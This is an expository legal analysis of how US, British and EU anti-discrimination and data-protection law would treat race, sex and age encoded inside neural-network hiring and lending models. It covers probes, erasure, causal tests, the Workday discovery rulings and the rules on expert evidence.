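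In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, its 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that considering race could help some applicants without harming others, reasoning that a college has a limited number of places. The ruling rested on the Constitution and on Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money, including many hospitals. It didn't decide what private employers may do under Title VII. But Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that the two statutes use nearly identical language, so employers have reason to expect similar arguments under Title VII.

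In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that claimants from majority groups do not have to show additional "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer discriminates against the majority. The lower courts had required this of Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who said that her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. A man who sues over being rejected by a fairness-trained screener would therefore face the same standard of proof as a woman who sues over a biased one.

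### Does every race-conscious correction need a justification?

Bent and other scholars have defended race-aware algorithms under the rules for affirmative action. These rules let an employer favour a disadvantaged group only under demanding conditions, for instance to correct a marked imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. The Harvard ruling makes this defence riskier. Bent also acknowledges that even a valid affirmative action plan does not excuse different cutoffs for different groups on an employment test.

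Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues against these scholars that a court should first ask whether a correction discriminates at all, and require a special justification only if it does. She notes that employers can lawfully collect data on race and try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. An engineer who adds missing data about Black workers, or stops a model from copying biased supervisors, removes a source of error without preferring anyone because of race.

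Kim also disputes that a correction takes something away from white applicants. Developers make many choices about data, goals and methods, and several equally accurate models may disagree about a particular person, so there is no single correct model that would have entitled that person to the job. Her argument is strongest if the company compares models before using any of them, and weaker once applicants have results, as in *Ricci*. The Harvard ruling also makes courts less receptive to the claim that a correction harms nobody.

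Kim classifies corrections by when and how designers take race into account. The findings of Lohaus and colleagues complicate this, because an engineer may use race only in training and still produce a network that adjusts scores by apparent race when it makes decisions. Kim accepts that some corrections are probably unlawful and that others fall in a grey area, including some that use race at the moment of decision. To classify a fairness-trained model, a court would need to know how the model uses race as well as how the engineer did. Testing the retrained model on matched pairs would help, as would swapping the race information inside it.

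The Trump administration takes a much stricter view of laws that require such corrections. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado statute on algorithmic discrimination. It argued that making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It also objected to the statute's exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Colorado repealed and replaced the statute on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). But Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the litigation was still running in October.

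The findings of Lohaus and colleagues support part of the administration's argument, because one common way to equalise outcomes can lead to different cutoffs for different groups. But a company can often reduce a disparity in other ways, such as dropping a requirement that the job doesn't need.

### Is erasing race a race-conscious act?

Erasure uses race at one stage, when an engineer computes a race direction from examples labelled by race. She can then apply the same formula to every file without knowing the applicant's race. The formula still affects the groups differently, because it moves Black and white applicants in opposite directions, to the midpoint between them.

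In an earlier example, a biased screener gave the Black systems administrator a score of 5 and an equally experienced white applicant a score of 7. After erasure, both scored 6. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 7, the white applicant loses his interview. He could cite *Ricci* to argue that the employer changed the model because of race.

The employer's best answer is that the white applicant's 7 included a point for being white, since the original model would have given him a 5 if he had been Black. The decision to erase race from the model was race-conscious, but the corrected model would give him a 6 whether he was white or Black, so race is no longer a but-for cause of his score. This fits Kim's category of removing unfairness, and if the employer makes the change before anyone applies, it also fits what *Ricci* allows in designing a test. Neither *Ricci* nor the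 Harvard ruling settles whether a court would agree.

The same defence fails if erasure removes lawful information. The screener that scored only experience never penalised women for their sex, but erasure would subtract a year of experience from every man and add a year to every woman. Men would then need four years of experience to get an interview and women would need two, just as with the two-headed network.

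A probe could give opposite results for these two models, although they make identical decisions. It would easily find sex in the two-headed network, which needs that information to adjust the scores. In the other model, a linear probe applied after the adjustment would do no better than chance, because the adjustment makes men's and women's average experience equal. A court that relied on the probe might condemn the employer with the two-headed network for using separate cutoffs and clear the other employer.

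## How do British and EU law treat attributes that a model infers?

An employer in Britain or the EU can't escape liability for direct discrimination by proving that nobody meant to discriminate. The need to show intent defeated Derek Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination in California, so good evidence that a model used an applicant's race or sex should count for more in Britain or the EU. Evidence that a model merely encodes the attribute is still weak, because the applicant has to connect it to the decision. EU law also regulates some inferences even if they never lead to worse treatment.

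### A swimming pool and a state pension

In the 1980s Eastleigh Borough Council let people of state pension age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so Mr James had to pay at an age when his wife got in free. The council wanted to help pensioners, but in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it had directly discriminated. According to the summary of the ruling in XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, intention and motive are irrelevant, and the question is whether the complainant would have received the same treatment but for his sex.

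The council's rule referred only to pension age, but pension age depended on sex. Lawyers call such a criterion inherently discriminatory. The EU's Court of Justice treats pregnancy the same way. An employer that refuses to hire a woman because she is pregnant discriminates by sex, even if it hires other women.

The two-headed network from the previous section gave women four extra points to equalise interview rates. Under *James*, a British employer using it would probably be discriminating directly against men, even with good intentions, unless it could rely on one of the narrow exceptions for positive action.

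Accurate predictions are usually no defence. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice stopped insurers from setting premiums by sex, even though sex helps to predict claims. Age is the main exception, because British and EU law both allow an employer to justify direct age discrimination as a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Proof that a model penalised someone for being over fifty therefore might not settle the case.

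### Electricity meters out of reach

Anelia Nikolova ran a shop in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. The electricity company, CHEZ, had hung the district's meters six to seven metres up, where customers couldn't read them. It said this was to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Nikolova, who did not identify as Roma, complained of ethnic discrimination.

In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the height at which the company mounted its electricity meters was direct discrimination if the company had chosen it because most residents were Roma. If ethnicity was not the reason, the company still had to justify the practice as indirect discrimination, the British and EU counterpart of disparate impact. EU Law Analysis (2015) notes that the Court also rejected the company's attempt to make applicants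 prove their ethnicity. According to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height before the Bulgarian court gave judgment.

A district is an imperfect proxy for ethnicity, as Nikolova's case shows. The ruling suggests that an imperfect proxy can support a discrimination claim if someone chose it because of the protected attribute. It also suggests that a model's mistakes about the attribute would not defeat a claim. If a screener encoded a white graduate of Howard as Black and marked him down for it, he could argue that he too had suffered racial discrimination.

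Scholars still dispute the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue that a person discriminates directly by treating someone adversely and regarding the protected attribute as a reason to do so. This definition covers a company that picks out districts because Roma people live there, but it covers a neural network only if a court accepts that a negative weight on race amounts to regarding race as a reason.

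### Capacity and use

The most detailed attempt to apply these cases to models comes from Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. They argue that a claimant alleging an inherently discriminatory criterion has to show two things:

- *Proxy capacity*: the model contains a criterion, or a combination of criteria, with an "inextricable link" to a protected attribute.
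- *Proxy use*: the model applies that criterion, and someone gets less favourable treatment as a result.

A model's ability to infer an attribute is not enough to show discrimination. An algorithm could probably predict skin colour from a collection of face photographs, but a system built on those photographs would not necessarily use that ability against anyone.

To count as used, the proxy must have significantly influenced the outcome, though it need not have been the main cause. It must also have been a reason for the treatment, not just part of the background. In one British case, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that this would not have happened but for her sex, but she lost because the tribunal found that the breakup was the reason. Weerts and colleagues think that a lower score can itself be less favourable treatment, although claimants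 are more likely to win if they lost the job or loan because of it. This view could help the systems administrator in the earlier example, whose race lowered his score by a point, even if he would have failed anyway.

The framework concerns the features that go into a model, and none of its examples are activations. But it does cover what Weerts and colleagues call complex proxies, in which several features reveal an attribute only in combination. Suppose a boys' school began to admit girls in a particular year. Neither attendance nor age alone reveals a person's sex, but every former pupil above a certain age is a man. A network can compute such combinations in its middle layers, so a learned internal proxy could be a complex proxy that no engineer chose. Weerts and colleagues suggest measuring capacity by testing how well a second model can predict the protected attribute from the suspect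 features, which is much the same test that a probe runs on activations.

A claimant would have to show that the model uses the same internal quantity that the probe detects, since a probe can draw on activations that don't affect the score. Erasure and swapping can help to show this. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor testing skin colour from outside the model would need photographs of people who differ only in skin colour, and erasure and swapping may also help with this difficulty.

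### How close must the fit be?

British judges require "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the protected attribute. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the attribute, but it need not disadvantage everyone with that attribute. Eastleigh's rule met this test because everyone it disadvantaged was a man, even though it disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64.

A probe's score measures something very different. Suppose 200 Black and 800 white people apply for a job, and a model lowers the score of any applicant an internal signal marks.

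| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants marked | 50 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| White applicants marked | 0 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.5% | 95% |
| Black share of those marked | 100% | 83% |

Signal B detects race much better, but only signal A meets the British test. An auditor who reports only balanced accuracy or AUROC therefore omits the figure a British judge would need, which is how many people outside the group the signal also flags. Most real representations of race will resemble signal B and would fail the British test.

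Under this test, the administrator's claim of direct sex discrimination might be stronger than his claim of direct race discrimination, unless the model also penalised graduates of comparable women's colleges. Morehouse is a men's college, but it admits students of any race, so a penalty for its graduates doesn't correspond exactly to race. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, similarly argues that a model discriminates directly if it gives a lower score for a girls' school than for a boys' school.

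The Court of Justice has been less strict. In *WABE* (2021) it said that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief was liable to be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Yet such a ban also applies to someone wearing a large political badge. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), however, it refused to treat a person's country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin.

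Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that judges look for a deterministic link between a criterion and a protected attribute rather than a high correlation, and usually ask whether the person would have met the criterion but for the protected attribute. They concede that no court has said this explicitly. In the 1994 US census data they use as an example, 2,328 of the 2,331 people recorded as a "wife" were women, and the word is defined by sex, so they consider that category almost certainly inextricable from sex. All 23 people from Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept that link, because the sample is tiny and ethnicity doesn't determine where someone was born.

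Kelly-Lyth notes that the Court of Justice has not said whether an overlap of 80%, 90% or nearly 100% is enough. No British or EU court has decided whether a quantity inside a neural network can be a "criterion". A claimant who relies on an imperfect internal representation would have a better chance under the EU cases than the British ones, but would still need to explain why the representation follows from race rather than merely correlating with it.

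### If the model resembles a biased recruiter

The claimant may not need to show that the model's inferences closely match people's actual attributes if the court compares the model to a person. Direct discrimination also covers decisions in which a protected attribute influenced the decision-maker's mind, even unconsciously. A recruiter who marks down everyone she takes to be Black discriminates even if she sometimes guesses wrong.

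In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Kelly-Lyth and Binns apply this idea to software. They argue that if a model learns to prefer one group's traits because biased recruiters favoured that group in the training data, it has automated the recruiters' bias and the law should treat it as direct discrimination. On this view, a causal test could provide strong evidence by showing that an imperfect representation of race lowers scores. A probe would again show only that the model could have been biased in this way.

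There are serious obstacles. Weerts and colleagues, who include all three of those scholars, leave this kind of discrimination out of their framework because judges have decided the cases intuitively and set no test that an engineer could apply. In *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), the Court of Appeal also held that a manager who innocently acts on a colleague's biased report does not directly discriminate. An employer could make the same argument about a manager who relied on a score.

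Kelly-Lyth would argue that an employer whose written procedure deducts five points for attending a girls' school is liable whatever the person adding up the points was thinking, and that using software should make no difference. The analogy is convincing for a rule that the employer adopted, but weaker for one that a model learned without anyone noticing. The EU directives help in the second case because they provide that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination" without requiring a culpable person. No British or EU court has settled the point.

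### When does an inference become sensitive data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Britain kept a very similar law when it left the EU.

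The Court of Justice has extended the special categories to information that people can only deduce. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their private interests. An ethics commission then published the declarations online. The Court held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner counted as processing special-category data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. Case C-252/21 (2023) concerned Meta's collection of data about its users' visits to other websites and apps. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Court held that data processing counts as special-category processing if it allows special-category information to be revealed. The Court added that it doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to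 obtain it.

Read literally, these rulings could cover activations that nobody has examined. If a lender's model computes activations for a named applicant, and a probe could recover her ethnicity from them, the processing arguably allows that information to be revealed. The lender's lack of interest in it does not change that.

But this reading would cover far too much, because a reader can also deduce race from the administrator's résumé, many surnames and most photographs. Under the GDPR's preamble, photographs are not automatically special-category data. In the Lithuanian case anyone could read the names online, and in the Meta case the company linked the visits to users' accounts. By contrast, a model typically overwrites its activations within a fraction of a second, and no person could interpret them without first training a probe on people whose ethnicity is known. A court could reasonably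 hold that activations reveal nothing until someone stores them and has a practical means of reading them, but no court has ruled on this. British judges would also have more freedom, since both rulings came after Britain left the EU's legal system and do not bind them.

The GDPR may restrict an auditor's test for hidden inferences about ethnicity in a lender's model more clearly than it restricts the inferences themselves. An auditor who runs an ethnicity probe on identifiable applicants produces a prediction of each person's ethnicity, and the European Data Protection Board has said that such inferences may be special-category data.

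### The ban on deducing race from bodies and voices

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to deduce their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Sex and age are not on the list. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

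Biometric data are data derived from people's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of typing. The ban therefore doesn't cover a program that reads the text of a résumé, however well the program encodes race. It could cover software that analyses video interviews, depending on the software's purpose. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe the ban as covering systems whose objective is to deduce one of the listed traits, such as a system that claims to deduce a person's race from their voice. Software that rates how clearly candidates speak doesn't have that objective, even if it encodes their race in the process, and neither does a diagnostic X-ray model.

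Under the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, the ban covers deducing people's race but not sorting them by skin colour. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it an open question whether the ban covers systems that are designed to avoid explicitly inferring race but produce similar outcomes. A causal test on the activations could be good evidence that a vendor had built such a system, but no court has said whether the ban would apply.

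The ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets. One of the Commission's examples is labelling that helps prevent a hiring algorithm from disadvantaging an ethnic group. The ban therefore probably does not apply to an auditor who labels test faces by race to train a probe. A company that runs the probe on every live candidate and records the result is much closer to what the Act forbids.

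### Permission to look for bias

An auditor who needs people's actual ethnicity can now rely on a broader permission to process it. The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems, roughly their developers, process special-category data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as employers, and to the developers and users of other AI systems and models.

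A company may still process sensitive data to find and correct bias only when this is strictly necessary, a standard that the EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep. Other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the purpose. An employer would have to explain, for instance, why invented résumés would not reveal the bias, and could support its case by pointing out that many probes fail on new kinds of text. No other party may have access to the sensitive data, which could make it hard to involve an outside auditor. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so the labels used to produce a probe result may be gone by the time an applicant sues.

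The article does not require organisations that gained the permission in 2026 to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty, but the same regulation postponed it.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on deducing race and the other listed traits from biometric data | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to process sensitive data to detect bias | 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
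| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

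### Who has to prove what?

Breaking the GDPR or the AI Act is not in itself discrimination, so a rejected applicant still has to bring a discrimination claim. British and EU law make that claim easier to prove, because once the claimant establishes facts from which a court could presume discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none.

In *CHEZ*, Nikolova argued that the burden of proof shifted because only Roma neighbourhoods received the high meters, as EU Law Analysis reported before the ruling. The Court of Justice left the decision to the Bulgarian court but pointed to several relevant facts. For example, the company had said it thought Roma people were mainly responsible for the tampering, and it had produced no evidence of the tampering. If the burden shifted, the company had to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity.

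A probe result alone probably would not shift the burden of proof. In *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a difference in sex and a difference in treatment show only that discrimination was possible, and that a claimant needs something more. A probe result is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't show any difference in treatment. In the earlier illustration, a positive probe raised the chance that a model used sex from 20% to 21%, while a positive causal test raised it to 80%. A court could readily presume discrimination from the causal test result. No British or EU court has yet ruled on either kind of evidence.

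A probe could still help to support a claim alongside other facts. Suppose a screener rejects far more Black applicants than white ones with similar qualifications, and the employer replies that its software can't distinguish applicants by race. A successful probe would discredit that reply. An employer's refusal to disclose any information can also help to establish the presumption of discrimination, as the Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012), although the court found that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired.

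In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) give internal evidence a similar supporting role. They had six small models rate how well jobs suited candidates with the same qualifications but different sex or race labels. When job advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", the models gave women lower ratings, and a further experiment identified the explicit label as the main cause. They then corroborated this result with a test of the associations between words in the models' internal representations. A claimant would do well to follow the same order, presenting a model's outputs first and then the internal evidence that supports them.

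Once the burden of proof has shifted, a defendant that used a neural network is at a disadvantage because the network is hard to interpret. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that a company will find it very difficult to show that a protected attribute was not the reason for a decision unless it clearly understands how its algorithm works. A probe that finds no trace of the attribute in the model would rarely be enough to show this, because probes can miss an encoding. Matched-pair tests large enough to detect a small penalty would be a better defence.

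## Can a litigant obtain internal evidence and put it before a court?

A rejected applicant can rarely test the model that made the decision without help, because one company holds the model and others may hold the records needed to test it. In the Workday case, a judge ruled in May 2026 that the company could withhold both its own bias tests and its customers' applicant records. A claimant who manages to test a model must then persuade a judge to admit the result. A well-controlled causal test has a fair chance of being admitted. A judge should probably exclude a probe result offered alone as proof that the model discriminated.

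### What an expert has to get hold of

An expert can run a matched-pair test just by submitting files and reading the answers. A probe requires the model's activations, so she needs either the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or someone at the company to run the model and record the activations. She also needs applications from people whose race, sex or age she knows, and the model version, prompt and settings used in the disputed decision.

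Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one side inspect, test or sample electronic data that the other side controls. The judge weighs the burden against the likely benefit. A probe takes little computing, so the burden is small. A company's better objection is that its weights are a trade secret. The judge could address this by restricting who sees the weights, or by having the company run the opposing expert's program on its own machines. For erasure or steering, the company would also have to let that program change the model's activations.

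Some vendors rent a language model from another developer and have never had its weights. The claimant would then have to subpoena the developer, which may have retired the version in question. A test of Workday's current software would also be poor evidence about an application Mobley sent in 2018. His applications go back to 2017, and Workday acquired HiredScore, the source of two of the three disputed features, only in 2024.

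The labels may not exist either. Mobley asked Workday for the group membership of the people in the data it had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that there was no such data, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles the case's disputes over evidence, accepted this in her discovery order of 19 May 2025. The 15,000 people who joined the age claim could state their own ages, but they are all 40 or over, because the age-discrimination statute protects only that group. An expert would still have to find younger applicants, since a probe needs examples from both groups to learn to tell them apart.

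### Why a similar open model won't do

An expert without access to the vendor's screener might test an open model instead. Suppose two vendors build screeners on the same open model and change only its last layer. The first vendor gives the race activation a weight of 0 and the second gives it a weight of −1, like the two versions of the screener in the first section. A Black applicant who sues either vendor would get the same result from a probe on the open model, though only the second vendor's screener penalises his race. Real vendors usually change more than the last layer, which makes the open model a worse substitute.

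Results of causal tests do not transfer reliably from one model to another either. In the mortgage experiment, steering mainly reversed decisions about white-named applicants in Gemma and about Black-named applicants in Qwen. In matched-pair hiring tests, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, while most later models favoured Black names. A claimant who tested a different model from the one the defendant used could therefore accuse the defendant of favouring the wrong group.

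The Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. An expert who tested Gemma and then testified about Workday's software would invite that objection. Testing a substitute such as Gemma is more useful early in a case, when a claimant wants to show that a résumé contains enough clues to race to justify testing Workday's own model.

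### The Workday discovery orders

In 2025 Workday also refused to hand over internal audit documents, arguing that its lawyers had curated even the underlying data. Judge Beeler asked both sides for further briefs, but the claimants never filed theirs. They raised the dispute again in April 2026, and she ruled on 29 May. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise the order for companies' lawyers in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

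The claimants wanted the data, code and results of Workday's bias tests. According to Favro, in *AI Governance*, the judge agreed that the material had "probative value" for disparate impact, even if it was "not the best evidence". But she held that attorney-client privilege protected all of it. Workday had stated that its lawyers curated the test data for legal advice rather than business purposes, and that it had not given the data to any regulator. She considered this more than "mere direction" by lawyers.

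The claimants had relied on *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that the privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, explains that the judge found a 2004 decision from Georgia, *Suboh v. BellSouth*, more applicable. Under *Suboh*, the raw data behind a statistical analysis are not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking. A table of 5,000 applicants whom a lawyer had picked and sorted for comparison could therefore be privileged, even though an individual applicant's score would not be.

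That reasoning fits the choice of data better than the results. A finding that a tool recommends Black applicants less often describes the product and not only the lawyer's thinking. Favro, who offers companies advice on securing the privilege, calls the ruling "a striking development".

Judge Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Control under Rule 34 means a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Under Workday's contract, customers own their content (CDF Labor Law, *AI Hiring Litigation*, 2026), and they can ask a court to block disclosure. A clause that let Workday disclose data under a court order did not give it control. The claimants can subpoena the employers instead, but some employers had already responded to subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to work together on the problem.

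The claimants did win access to Workday's own workforce filings. These include EEO-1 reports, which count a company's employees by job category, race and sex, and documents for the federal office that monitors government contractors. Because Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, the judge found the filings relevant to its "knowledge of potential demographic disparities when utilizing AI tools", Maatman and colleagues report. The filings will do little to support an intent claim, since knowing about a disparity does not prove intent under *Feeney*. EEO-1 reports also leave out age and rejected applicants.

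The last request was for applicants' names and other identifying details. Judge Beeler called it moot because the claimants had conceded in their subpoenas that they did not need names. But an expert who had to estimate applicants' race from their names would need them.

On 24 June, Judge Lin described the ruling as "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law", according to Houston Harbaugh. District judges apply that lenient standard when reviewing a magistrate judge's decisions about evidence, so she did not have to say whether she would have ruled the same way. Neither judge's decision binds other courts.

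The code in dispute was for testing Workday's AI program, although Houston Harbaugh writes that the claimants were after the program's "guts". The order did not decide whether the claimants' own expert could examine the models. She would not need every application to do so. A probe might need a few thousand with reliable labels, while the claimants put the number sent through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 at more than 356 million, according to the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230. A request for one version of one feature, with a sample of files from a few employers, would be much harder to refuse as too burdensome.

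### Showing the good test and hiding the bad one

A company can lose, or "waive", the privilege through its own conduct. The claimants argued that Workday had done so by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and giving some 2023 test data to an outside auditor. Judge Beeler was not persuaded. She held that the fact sheet did not waive the privilege because mentioning the "mere existence" of the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough.

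Relying on the results in court is much riskier. Suppose a company's lawyers commission two matched-pair tests. The first uses a bare prompt and finds no racial gap, and the second uses a customer's real prompt and finds a gap of 8 percentage points. If the company shows a jury only the first, the claimant will demand the second. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, a company that intentionally waives privilege over some material also waives it over undisclosed material on the same subject if the two "ought in fairness to be considered together". These two tests almost certainly should be. Houston Harbaugh notes that Workday had not argued in the lawsuit that its tools were unbiased, so it avoided this problem.

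Lawyers can partly get around this by using two experts. The other side usually cannot question an expert who was hired for a lawsuit but will not testify. A company could therefore have one expert try many tests in private, then call a second expert to run only the tests that favoured the company. Claimants can do the same, and either side could find favourable results because they depend heavily on the prompt, layer and strength of an edit. The best safeguard is to give both sides' experts access to the same model.

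### Why a company might prefer not to look

What a claimant can obtain depends largely on who ran the test and why. Favro contrasts the Workday ruling with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which a court treated a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs as an ordinary business document, even though a lawyer was apparently involved. An engineer who probes her employer's screener on her own initiative would have an even weaker claim to privilege.

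| How the company tests | Can a claimant get the results? | Can the company use them in its defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers test as routine quality control | Probably | Yes |
| It prepares tests for a regulator | Probably | Yes |
| Lawyers curate the tests for legal advice | Probably not | Only by risking the privilege |
| It never tests | There are none | No |

Probing is especially unattractive to a company. Most harmless models may encode sex or race, so an engineer who runs a probe will probably create a record that the company's model can identify Black applicants, while learning almost nothing about whether it treats them worse. A causal test is more informative, but a positive result is more damaging, because a company that keeps using the tool afterwards will have trouble denying that it knew why scores fell.

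Testing through lawyers reduces this risk but makes the findings harder to use. Workday limited access to its bias tests to people who needed them for legal advice. Engineers could presumably act on a lawyer's instruction to change the model, but as more of them see the results, the testing looks more like ordinary product development.

Ignorance helps a company in a disparate-treatment case, where the claimant has to prove intent, but it is no defence to disparate impact. In Britain or the EU, a company that has never tested its model will struggle to prove that race was not the reason for a decision. CDF Labor Law also warns that if a US employer fails to keep data on adverse impact, a claimant or agency may infer such an impact from the gap in its records. Employers therefore have a stronger incentive to avoid testing a model's internals, which nobody expects them to do, than to avoid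 keeping basic records of who applied and who was hired.

### The self-test privilege for lenders

Congress tried to weaken this incentive for lenders in 1996. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, neither a regulator nor an applicant can obtain the results of a lender's voluntary "self-test" for use in a credit-discrimination case. This privilege does not require a lawyer to choose the data. But the lender must have designed the test specifically to check its compliance with the Act, and the test must produce information that the lender could not derive from its loan files or other credit records. The privilege does not cover the fact that the lender ran a test or the method it used. Title VII has no equivalent privilege for employers.

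In the classic self-test, pairs of testers visit a bank posing as customers. Submitting invented applications that differ only in the name is similar. Probing a model while it processes those applications would probably also qualify as a self-test, because no loan file contains the results.

It is more doubtful that probing a model on real applications counts as a self-test. The official commentary on Regulation B excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files from self-testing, and although no loan file contains activations, the lender computes them from one. The lender might argue that the race labels were new, since the regulation allows it to ask applicants their race for a self-test. A cautious lender would use invented files, even though a probe that works on them may fail on real ones.

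If a test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must take corrective action to keep the privilege. In the earlier illustration, a positive probe left the chance that a model used sex at 21%, below that threshold, while a positive causal test raised it to 80%. A lender could therefore keep a probe result confidential and change nothing, but after a convincing causal test it would have to fix the problem or lose the privilege. It also loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or uses them in its defence.

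### Would the result meet the test for expert evidence?

Relevance is easy to establish. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case any more or less probable, so raising the probability from 20% to 21% is enough.

Expert evidence must also satisfy Rule 702. The side that offers it must show that it will probably help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors for judging reliability, including whether others can test the method, whether it has undergone peer review, its error rate, the standards for using it, and whether specialists generally accept it.

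| Factor | Probe | Causal test inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Held-out files | New applicants and prompts |
| Error rate | Measurable for recognising race, unknown for recognising discrimination | Partly measurable, with random edits and same-race swaps |
| Standards | No fixed rule for choosing layers or controls | No fixed rule for the size or place of an edit |
| General acceptance | Accepted for finding encoding, not for proving use | Accepted for studying causes, with known distortions |

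An expert could truthfully testify that her probe classifies 95% of held-out applicants correctly, and a juror might mistake the 5% error rate for the chance that the accusation is wrong. To weigh the accusation, the court needs to know how often the probe would succeed on a model that doesn't use race in its decisions, and nobody has measured that for hiring models.

A causal test can produce a more useful figure. Suppose erasing the race direction shrinks a gap in interview rates from 6 percentage points to 1, and only 12 of 1,000 random edits of the same size shrink it as much. A random edit would then produce such a result 1.2% of the time. The direction could still capture social class as well as race, so the expert would also need pairs of applicants who differ in race or class but not both. She should choose the layer and the size of the edit before seeing the results.

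To dispute general acceptance, a defendant could cite the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses. A judge could reasonably let an expert testify that a model's activations contain information about race, but bar her from concluding from this alone that the model rejected anyone because of race. Against causal tests, the defendant would object that some edits produce activations no real applicant has. That objection would be strong against a fortyfold push. It would be much weaker against an edit that moves applicants to the midpoint between two groups, is tested on the employer's own prompt, and doesn't harm the model's other abilities.

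### The proposed rule on AI evidence

The federal courts' evidence committee has also drafted a rule for AI output, Rule 707. Its chair explains in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, that the rule is meant for cases in which a party offers the output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran a facial recognition program but does not know how it works. That party would have to meet the same requirements as under Rule 702, ordinarily by providing an expert.

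The draft defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include a probe, which is a machine that makes predictions. But a litigant would almost always need an expert to explain a probe, and Furman notes that Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert relies on AI. The new rule would therefore change little for evidence from inside a model. It would mainly stop a party from giving the jury a probe's output, such as "Black, 88%" for an applicant, without a witness who can be questioned about it.

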